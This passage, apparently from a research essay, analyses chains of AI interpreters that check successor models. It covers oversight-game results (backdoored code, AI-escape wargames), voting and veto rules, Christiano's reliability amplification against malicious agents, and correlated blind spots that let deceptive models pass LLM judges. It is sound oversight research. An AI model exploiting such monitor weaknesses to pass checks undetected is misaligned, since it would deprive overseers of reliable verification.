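| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden adversary in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

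A Debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games, which makes Debate look far better than the rest. Two steps of guessing would succeed only 25% of the time, but a designer can always use a single step, so the estimate for Debate levels off near 50% as the gap grows instead of dropping towards zero. At 51.7%, the chain does barely better than a single guess. A shorter account of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success near zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, which can only apply to the other games.

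In Backdoor Code, overseers have the higher rating when general ability is low, but adversaries improve faster. The best number of steps is therefore two over a middle range of gaps and falls back to one for larger gaps. Adversaries improved because more capable models more often produced a fault that worked as intended, though their working faults were no harder to detect. When a model failed to produce a working fault, the overseer won by default. Newer models are much better programmers, so overseers would presumably win by default less often today.

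All four estimates are extrapolations. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The researchers also ran only single steps and calculated the chain results by multiplication.

### How rare flaws change the best number

These games always include an adversary, so the rate at which the overseer loses is comparable to an interpreter's miss rate, not to ε. The difference can change the best number of steps. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that only one candidate in ten is flawed, that developers replace rejected candidates, and that the overseer never rejects a sound one. In the harder of the two worked cases, ε is then 8.6% for a single step, 6.0% for each of two steps and 4.8% for each of three. The chain succeeds 91.4% of the time with one step, 88.4% with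 two and 86.3% with three, so one step is now best.

Because ε can't exceed 10% here, even a huge gap does limited harm, while every extra step adds risk. In the easy case, three steps are still best, with a success rate of 99.7%, compared with 99.4% for one step.

Skipping the intermediate models on this basis would be rash. The calculation assumes that a much more capable candidate is no more likely to be flawed than a slightly more capable one, and nobody has shown that. It also leaves out false alarms, as do some of the game results. In Backdoor Code, for example, an overseer that flagged every program would never lose.

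### Chains in which models teach each other

Researchers have run experiments on multi-step chains in which each model trains the next. They involve teaching rather than checking, but they compare small steps with large ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong "student" models on the answers of weaker "teacher" models. It measured how much each student closed the gap between its teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students closed a smaller share of the gap when the teacher was much weaker, and adding two intermediate models helped, especially with the largest students. Intermediate models helped only a little on language tasks, and not at all on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In those two settings, a larger gap had not reduced the share that students closed. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which splitting a gap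 helps only if large gaps are disproportionately harmful.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that students improved more when teacher and student were closer in size. But two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whole chains.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also used chess puzzles in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations which answers were probably right, and gave the student only those. A 14-billion-parameter model at the end of a chain solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the weakest teacher. The chain's advantage grew with the size of the student. Without the filter, the chain reached 39.1% and direct teaching 38.1%, so most of the chain's advantage depended on removing bad answers at each step. Training the filter required puzzles with known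 answers, and a chain of interpreters would lack known answers for its later targets.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, had teachers score the student's own attempts at maths problems, word by word. All eight chains through intermediate sizes did worse than direct teaching by the smallest expert, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. At 14 billion parameters, the full chain reached 76.8% and direct teaching 77.7%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but direct teaching did better in every comparison.

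Direct teaching already worked well in this setting. A teacher that scored 39.8% produced a student that scored 77.7%, which left little for intermediate steps to improve. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the first expert learned. One of their intermediate models scored 53.0%, well above the original teacher, yet its student did slightly worse than the original teacher's student. Evidently, a more capable model isn't always a better teacher, and the same could be true of interpreters.

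Older research studies a single model that adapts to gradually changing data by training on its own guesses. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proved that, under its assumptions, adapting in one jump can leave the model with no correct answers, while small steps limit the error, though it can still grow by a constant factor at every step. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) derived an optimal number of steps from a similar bound.

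In image-recognition experiments, *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) found that accuracy rose with the number of steps up to a threshold and then dropped quickly for the standard method. The drop could be due to accumulated errors or to too little training at each step, because the total amount of training was fixed. A chain's designer faces the same problem if a fixed amount of effort has to be divided among the links.

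### What carries over to interpretability

The trade-off carries over to chains of interpreters because it arises arithmetically whenever a check between equals can fail and larger gaps are disproportionately hard. The 400-point estimates don't carry over, because models in the games were prompted to play the adversary, while an interpreter can miss a mechanism that nothing is trying to hide. For the estimates to apply, the adversary's slope would have to describe how much harder models become to interpret as they become more capable, and nobody has measured that on a comparable scale. Engels and colleagues also warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could raise or lower the total error.

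No study from 2026 appears to have rerun the four games with newer models. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) cites the analysis and offers a theory of how to allocate oversight, which it says the original lacks. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides some newer evidence on the overseer's slope. It found that more capable models were generally better auditors, with a correlation of 0.59 across nine models. The range of capabilities was narrow and the models differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that capability caused the improvement.

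Two newer studies make the Debate result harder to generalise. In the original games, stronger judges may have done better partly because they already knew more of the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges knew before the debate and found the result stated in its title. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit in only three of five model pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single rating for each model can't capture these conditions, so a chain's designer would need to test the pair of models at each link.

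Reading activations might give the overseer a better slope than the games suggest. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple lie detectors on models' activations and used them to decide which answers needed a more reliable reviewer during training. With the detectors set to catch 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, undetected deception in the trained models fell from 34% at one billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. Honest and deceptive answers were easier to tell apart in the larger models' activations. If the same were true of the mechanisms that matter to a chain, more capable targets could in some respects be easier to check.

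The detectors worked much worse when their training data came from a different task. When set to catch 90% of deceptive answers, a detector trained on the same task wrongly flagged 1.9% of one Qwen model's honest answers, while detectors trained on other tasks flagged between 43% and 67%. Each detector is also specific to one model's activations, so every generation would need a new detector and new examples of answers that people already knew were honest or deceptive.

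## Repeated checks that fail independently

Designers can lower the error rate of each link in a chain of any length by having several interpreters examine the same model. A second examination of the same target, by another interpreter or another method, is a *re-check*. Re-checks help a great deal if the checkers fail independently, meaning that one checker's mistake about a model doesn't make the others more likely to get that model wrong. Real interpreters may share blind spots, so calculations that assume independence are close to a best case.

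### One veto or a majority

Suppose, as before, that an interpreter misses 20% of flawed models and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. Three such interpreters examine each model, and any one of them can reject it. A flawed model passes only if all three miss the flaw, which happens 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. But a sound model must also pass all three, which happens only 0.95³ of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14.3%.

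If the majority decides instead, the verdict is wrong when at least two of the three checkers are wrong. For checkers with an error rate of *e*, that has a probability of

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, but the miss rate falls only from 20% to 10.4%. The table gives ε for both rules, again assuming that one candidate in ten is flawed.

| Rule | Flaws missed | Sound models rejected | ε | Ten links: chance of failure |
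|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 20% | 5% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Any of three can reject | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The veto does much better because each extra checker with a veto divides ε by about five, while wrongful rejections hardly affect it. However, developers discard 23% of their candidates instead of 12.5%. With ten vetoes they would lose 40% of their sound models, and with fifty, 92%.

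The difference between the rules is even larger with the miss rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on planted behaviours. Investigators using the best tool missed 42%, so three independent investigators would miss 7.4% with a veto and 38% with a majority vote. Investigators using only chat missed 64.5%, and a majority vote of three would raise that to 71%. The false-alarm rate for such an audit is unknown, but if it were 30% per investigator, three investigators with a veto would reject two thirds of all sound models.

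Rules between these two are also possible. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had one AI model write an answer and *n* checkers vote on it. If fewer than *k* of them approved, the model wrote a new answer, much as developers in a chain replace a rejected candidate. Their formula for the share of approved answers that are bad is the formula for ε, with the group's approval rates in place of a single checker's.

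Watts and Sokol tested their formula on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini could solve, but a user then insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. A single checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the approved answers were wrong, close to the predicted 15.5%. They say an answer needed four approvals to pass, but their prediction fits their formula only if three were enough. With four, the formula predicts under 4%. The test was small and used a single problem, but it shows that the calculation can work with real checkers.

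### How many checkers a long chain needs

Suppose that every checker gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, on flawed and sound models alike, and that every wrong verdict counts as a failed link. With one checker per link, a chain of ten links fails 40% of the time. If each link instead uses the majority verdict of three checkers, its error rate falls to 0.7% and the chain fails 7% of the time. With five checkers per link, the chain fails about 1.2% of the time.

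Much longer chains need surprisingly few extra checkers. The table gives the smallest odd number that keeps the total risk below 2%.

| Links | Checkers per link | Chance that the chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1.0% |

Each extra pair of checkers cuts a link's error rate to about a sixth. A chain ten times as long has ten times as many chances to fail, so each link needs a tenth of the error rate to keep the whole chain as reliable. Two or three more checkers per link are usually enough for that, so the number of checkers per link grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

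The general rule comes from two upper bounds. The error rate of a majority of *m* independent checkers is at most (4*e*(1 − *e*))<sup>*m*/2</sup> if *e* is below one half, and the risk over *n* links is at most *n* times the risk at one. To keep the total risk below *R*, it is therefore enough to have

*m* ≥ 2 ln(*n*/*R*) / ln(1 / (4*e*(1 − *e*)))

The required number of checkers grows without limit as *e* approaches one half, because the denominator approaches zero, and no number of checkers is enough when *e* equals one half.

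### Better than chance on the model at hand

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) give the modern version for AI agents. If the agents' errors are independent given the true answer, and each agent is right slightly more often than chance, the error of a vote falls exponentially with the number of agents. By the same theorem, adding checkers makes a majority less reliable when each is wrong more often than right. If each checker is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

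The checkers' error rate on the model being examined matters more than their average error rate, and the two can be very different. Suppose that 4% of models are deceptive in a way that fools each checker 80% of the time, and that each checker is wrong about just under 2% of the other models. The average error rate is still 5%. But a majority of three is wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% if each checker had an independent 5% chance of error on every model. A majority of five is wrong 3.8% of the time. Adding more checkers pushes the error rate towards 4%, because a large majority is almost always wrong about the models that fool most checkers and almost always right about the rest.

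A checker can have high overall accuracy without being able to tell good work from bad. If nine candidates in ten are sound, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time, and a thousand such checkers would still approve everything. For that reason, the short online note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* requires that a checker accept correct work more often than incorrect work. Watts and Sokol need a stricter condition for failures to keep falling as they add checkers: at least one good answer must get more approval than any bad one. When they allowed for some wrong answers being more convincing than others, their estimate of the resources needed for each tenfold reduction in failures rose from 3.8 to 9.9 times those needed for an unchecked answer.

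In practice, too, extra votes help only up to a point. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI judges decide whether long records of other AI systems' work met specific requirements, a yes-or-no task fairly close to passing or rejecting a model. Most of the gain from having the same judge vote repeatedly came from the first three to five votes. By then the random mistakes had mostly averaged out, and further votes could not correct the mistakes a judge made consistently.

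*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting can also do harm. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first and 65.7% for the second. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting discards the right answers it occasionally gives. Average accuracy still rose because the losses were mostly small and the gains, though rarer, were larger. The same mechanism applies to a good interpreter, but the percentages don't, because these were old models answering questions that were hard for them.

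Agreement between the votes did not reliably show whether an answer was right either. On the questions where the votes agreed most, one model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, and the other's only 28.6%. Bahuguna has no explanation for this. People would naturally treat a unanimous verdict in a chain as strong evidence, but on a hard target it might not be.

Developers can roughly estimate in advance how much voting will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two answers per case, on cases with known answers, are enough to bound how much accuracy a larger vote can add. Developers could plant behaviours in test models, run an interpreter twice on each model, and count how often it failed both times. If its error rate were 5% on every model, it would fail twice on 0.25% of them. In the example with deceptive models,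 it would fail twice on 2.6%, about ten times as often, although the average error rate is still 5%.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

Iterated amplification, the method behind the idea of a chain, has a similar compounding problem. Combining many copies of a model into a more capable team makes failure more likely, because one bad copy can spoil the result. In October 2016 Christiano proposed adding a step called reliability amplification to each round to bring the failure rate back down.

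In the simplest version, an agent is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and malicious with probability ε. (Here ε describes an agent, not a link.)

1. Draw three agents independently.
2. Let them talk for a while, and have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approval.

If all three agents are well-meaning, the action should be fine. If two are malicious, the scheme fails, but the chance of that is only about 3ε². If exactly one is malicious, which has a probability of about 3ε, picking a proposal at random would fail a third of the time. That gives a total failure rate of about ε, no better than a single agent. The scheme therefore helps only if the two well-meaning agents can recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better than chance. In the best case they always can, and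 the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

Suppose that each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten. A starting rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and a perfect reliability step then cuts it to 0.03%, so the system becomes both more capable and more reliable. If the starting rate is 1%, it rises to 10% and the same step cuts it only to 2.8%, so the system becomes less reliable with every round. With these numbers, the break-even starting rate is about 0.3%. Christiano hoped that the starting rate could be low enough, and he called his condition for success "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

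Ordinary majority voting assumes a single correct answer that all the working copies will give, but Christiano's agents may have many acceptable actions to choose from. Suppose there are 99 good actions and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. The agents that pick good actions won't necessarily pick the same one, and unless they can reach a consensus, the failure rate stays at 1%. A series of decisions makes this harder. If the group adopts one agent's first move, the others may not know the plan behind it, so they couldn't continue if that agent later failed. They would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

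The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. A malicious superintelligence could probably outmanoeuvre two well-meaning humans in a discussion, even though they could outvote it. Arguing also takes time away from working on the problem, so the group may be less capable than one agent working alone.

Some of these difficulties are smaller for interpreters. A verdict is either a pass or a rejection, so verdicts can be counted even if the checkers describe a mechanism in different but reasonable ways. The checkers can also examine a model separately, so that none of them can persuade the others. The drawback is that a checker that finds real evidence of a flaw should be able to show it to the others. With a veto, people can still examine the evidence from the one checker that objected.

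A reader of Christiano's proposal raised a more basic objection. The scheme assumes that an agent has a small chance of failing on any given input. If there are inputs on which almost every copy fails, the vote makes failure on those inputs more likely. The reader thought that treating a failure as a change in the agent's motives that doesn't depend on the input could avoid this problem, but wondered where such failures would come from.

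Christiano treated bad inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make such inputs harder to find. He suggested splitting each input into pieces so that no copy sees all of it, but later added that this can't work on its own. In a chain of interpreters, the input is the target model. If that model has a mechanism that no copy can recognise, every copy fails on it and reliability amplification doesn't help.

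### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting along a chain to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 1,000 errors on average.

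MAKER gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It kept collecting answers to the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of all the others. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), a required lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

This holds for *p* above one half. With an error rate of 5%, a lead of three reduces the error to 0.015% and takes 3.3 votes on average. A fixed panel of seven would be slightly less accurate and need twice as many votes, because it takes as many on easy steps as on disputed ones. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To have at least a 95% chance of finishing without an error, a task of ten steps needs a lead of two, and a task of a million steps needs a lead of six.

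MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. Three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with further votes. One step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

The errors were close to independent, partly because the researchers filtered the model's answers. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, they discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model often produced such answers when its reasoning went wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more steps than would be expected if the errors were independent.

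The steps were also unusually easy to vote on. The prompt contained the full strategy, so the model only had to apply a rule to the current position and the previous move. Each step had one right answer, and votes counted together only if they matched exactly, so no one had to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Because the researchers could calculate the right answers beforehand, they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. That rate stayed about the same as they added disks.

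A link in a chain of interpreters has hardly any of these advantages. Passes and rejections are easy to count, but no known procedure derives the right verdict from a model's activations. People know the right verdict only for planted behaviours. Later targets are also more capable than earlier ones, so there is no reason to expect the error rate to stay constant.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how much the steps matter by comparing Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places on a line. The prompt again included the strategy. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every Hanoi step. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps but exceeded 50% on a few in the longer versions. On those steps the model kept making the same mistake, and extra votes did not help.

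It did help to have the model predict several moves ahead and combine predictions that started from different positions, since a wrong move may lead to a contradiction later. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces per block, while strictly separate steps failed beyond 11. An interpreter could similarly test what a finding implies elsewhere in the target instead of asking the same question again.

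### When earlier votes chose the voters

All the calculations so far assume fresh checkers with a fixed error rate at every link. In a real chain, the checkers are models that earlier checkers voted to approve, so they may have inherited flaws.

Information theorists have studied a simplified form of this problem. In *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018) start with one node that holds a single bit, 0 or 1. Each node in the next layer receives copies of the bit from randomly chosen nodes in the layer before, and every copy has a probability δ of arriving flipped. The node adopts the majority value of its copies and passes it on. They ask whether the original bit can still be recovered after many layers. In a chain of AI interpreters, a layer can represent a generation of several separately built models, and the bit can represent the soundness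 that people established at the start.

Suppose that each node hears three others. If a share *x* of one layer holds the wrong bit, a message from that layer is wrong with probability

*q* = *x*(1 − δ) + (1 − *x*)δ

and the next layer's share of wrong nodes is about 3*q*² − 2*q*³. With δ at 5%, the share of wrong messages goes from 5% to 5.7%, then 5.8% and 5.9%, and it stops there. Each round of voting removes as much error as the next round of noise adds. The table gives the level at which the error settles for different amounts of noise.

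| Noise (δ) | Wrong messages in the long run | Wrong nodes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 15% | 31.1% | 23.0% |
| Above 16.7% | 50% | 50% |

The error stays bounded only if δ is below 1/6. Von Neumann had already found this threshold by a heuristic argument for a related system, in which messages arrive perfectly but each voter makes a mistake with probability δ. In that system, the voters' error rate matches the column for wrong messages, so at 5% noise it settles near 6%. This is probably the better comparison for interpreters, which make mistakes of their own. Makur and colleagues proved that below 1/6, a majority vote of the last layer recovers the bit more often than chance, however many layers there are. Above 1/6, when every node follows the majority, no method can recover the bit from the last layer unless the layers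 grow exponentially in size.

The result holds only if the layers are wide enough. In a layer of fixed size, most of the nodes may go wrong together, and over enough layers this will happen. Suppose that every generation has three models, each receives messages from all three of its predecessors without noise, and each then makes its own mistake 5% of the time. A sound majority turns into a flawed one at 0.7% of links. The chance of this happening is 7% over ten links and 52% over a hundred. With five models per generation, the ten-link figure falls to about 1.2%. The numbers and the remedy are the same as for fresh checkers. Makur and colleagues proved that a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of layers is enough when the noise is below the threshold, and that slower growth is not enough when the number of messages per node is fixed.

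A single line of models has no such protection, because each model hears only one predecessor and has nothing to compare the message with. After *n* links the bit is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2δ)<sup>*n*</sup>) / 2

If each model in a chain has a 5% chance of flipping the bit it passes on, the last model's bit is wrong 33% of the time after ten links and 49.7% of the time after fifty, which is practically a coin toss. A tree in which each model receives the bit from only one predecessor can preserve it, but only if the layers grow exponentially.

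Width would be expensive for a chain of interpreters. Developers would have to build at least three separate models at every generation, because copies of one model would share its flaws. The theorem also assumes that noise is equally likely to spoil a right bit and to repair a wrong one, whereas flawed interpreters may favour flawed successors. And voting preserves whatever the majority holds, including a flaw once most of a generation has it.

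The noise also has to be below the threshold, which rises as each new model gets input from more predecessors. The threshold is 23% with five predecessors and 27% with seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. With its best tool, the AuditBench investigator missed planted behaviours 42% of the time. If interpreters made mistakes that often on all kinds of models, each new model would need input from about 60 independent predecessors.

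## Checkers that share blind spots

Interpreters may have a *shared blind spot*, a defect that several of them miss for the same reason, so adding more of them does not help. Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. The idea of writing the same program several times and choosing each output by a vote among the versions dates back to 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

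### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and the teams tend to find the same ones hard.

The same argument applies to interpreters. Suppose 90% of the mechanisms that matter are easy to find and 10% are hard, and each interpreter misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. Each interpreter's average miss rate is 5%, so if their errors were independent, two interpreters would both miss 0.25% of all mechanisms. Instead, they both miss 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, and almost all of these are hard ones. Three interpreters all miss 0.7%, 55 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

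This happens even though neither interpreter influences the other. If the first misses a mechanism, there is an 82% chance the mechanism is a hard one, so the second misses it 34% of the time instead of 5%.

If θ is the chance that an interpreter of this kind misses a particular mechanism, the general rule is

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example this is 0.25% + 1.44%. A variance cannot be negative, so two checkers built in the same way never do better than independent checkers would, and they do equally well only if every mechanism is equally hard.

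Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result, which replaces the variance with a covariance:

P(both miss) = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance between two interpreters' misses can be negative. If the second interpreter has the same 5% miss rate but finds a different 10% of mechanisms hard, both miss only 0.09% of mechanisms, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. A designer can gain a lot from a second checker that is no more accurate than the first, as long as it struggles with different mechanisms.

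### A floor that more checkers cannot lower

Extra interpreters still help in the first example, because each has a 59% chance of catching even a hard mechanism. But there may be flaws that no available interpreter can recognise. A common-cause model allows for this by splitting each checker's error rate into a part shared by all checkers and an independent part.

Suppose again that each checker gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, that the majority decides, and that every wrong verdict counts as a failed link. If the checkers share 30% of their errors, they are all wrong together in 1.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, each is wrong about 3.6% of the time, independently of the others.

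| Checkers per link | Independent: link error | Independent: ten links fail | 30% shared: link error | 30% shared: ten links fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.54% | 14.4% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 1.50% | 14.0% |

Adding checkers cannot bring a link's failure rate below 1.5%, so a chain of ten links fails at least 14% of the time. A different voting rule would not help, because every checker is wrong in the shared cases. With seven independent checkers per link, a chain of 100 links failed less than 2% of the time, but with these shared errors it fails 78% of the time.

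Testing checkers in pairs cannot reveal this floor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more models, the error rates of every model and every pair do not determine how often all the models fail together. If the shared part is 1.57% instead of 1.5%, the two examples above have the same error rates for one checker (5%) and for two (1.7%). But ten checkers all fail on about 1.6% of cases in the common-cause example, compared with 0.001% in the example with hard mechanisms. A developer who plans to use ten checkers should therefore run all ten on planted behaviours and count how many all ten miss.

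### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs have independent errors. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, reports that each version went through a million automated tests, and that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent errors at the 99% confidence level.

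*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the program versions as extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected. High individual reliability evidently does not guarantee that the remaining failures are unrelated.

Littlewood and Rushby think engineers have drawn too negative a conclusion from such results. In Knight and Leveson's work, extra versions improved reliability considerably on average. Airbus aircraft have also flown for many years with separately designed flight-control software and apparently no critical failure. But it is hard to know how much a second version helps in a particular system. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, nobody can assume that they fail together only once in a million.

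### How often language models fail together

Language models have more in common than those 27 programmers did, since they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

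Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. This is a problem for a chain because its later interpreters may make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

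For a pass-or-reject verdict, the more useful figure is how often every model is wrong on the same question. Chen measured this on open-ended maths problems, programming problems and multiple-choice science questions, mostly with models current in mid-2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives the figure for 15 models on legal questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The last column of the table shows the share of the best model's mistakes that fell on questions every other model also got wrong.

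| Task | Models | Best model wrong | All models wrong | Share of best model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, open answers | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 31% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% | 17% |
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 18% |

The assumed 30% is therefore within the range for ordinary tasks, but nobody has measured the corresponding figure for interpreters. The programming figure is also based on only five problems and the maths figure on only 17, and the answer key may be wrong for some of the maths problems.

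The zero for science is probably due to the multiple-choice format. With 52 models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer, if only by luck. When Chen asked the models 79 of the science questions without the options, there were ten that no model got right. An interpreter describing an unknown mechanism has no list of options either, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

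Kohli also calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges, from seven companies, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Giving more weight to the better judges made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

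A unanimous verdict was also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. The judges were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o.

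### Judges that prefer models like themselves

Shared mistakes can also bias a judge towards some models over others. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy.

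An interpreter with this bias would tend to approve successors that share its flaws, which is the condition under which a flaw lasts for many generations. This requires no intent, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, for the same reason. If interpreters behave similarly, a weak interpreter examining a stronger candidate may raise false alarms about abilities the weaker one lacks, while overlooking the faults they share.

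### How to make checks differ

Using a model from another company is the simplest way to make a second check different. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by having 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They used probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. Pairs from different families made less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 with one type of probe). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

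Gorbett and colleagues explain this with the formula

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims. Their probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the false claims, so the first term was large and a lower correlation could do little about it. The balance is different for accurate checkers. With error rates of 5%, the first term is only 0.25%, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 2.0% to 1.5%. Halving both error rates would reduce them to 0.9%, if the correlation stayed at 0.36. Diversity is therefore worth more to a good pair of checkers than the experiment suggests, but accuracy is worth more still.

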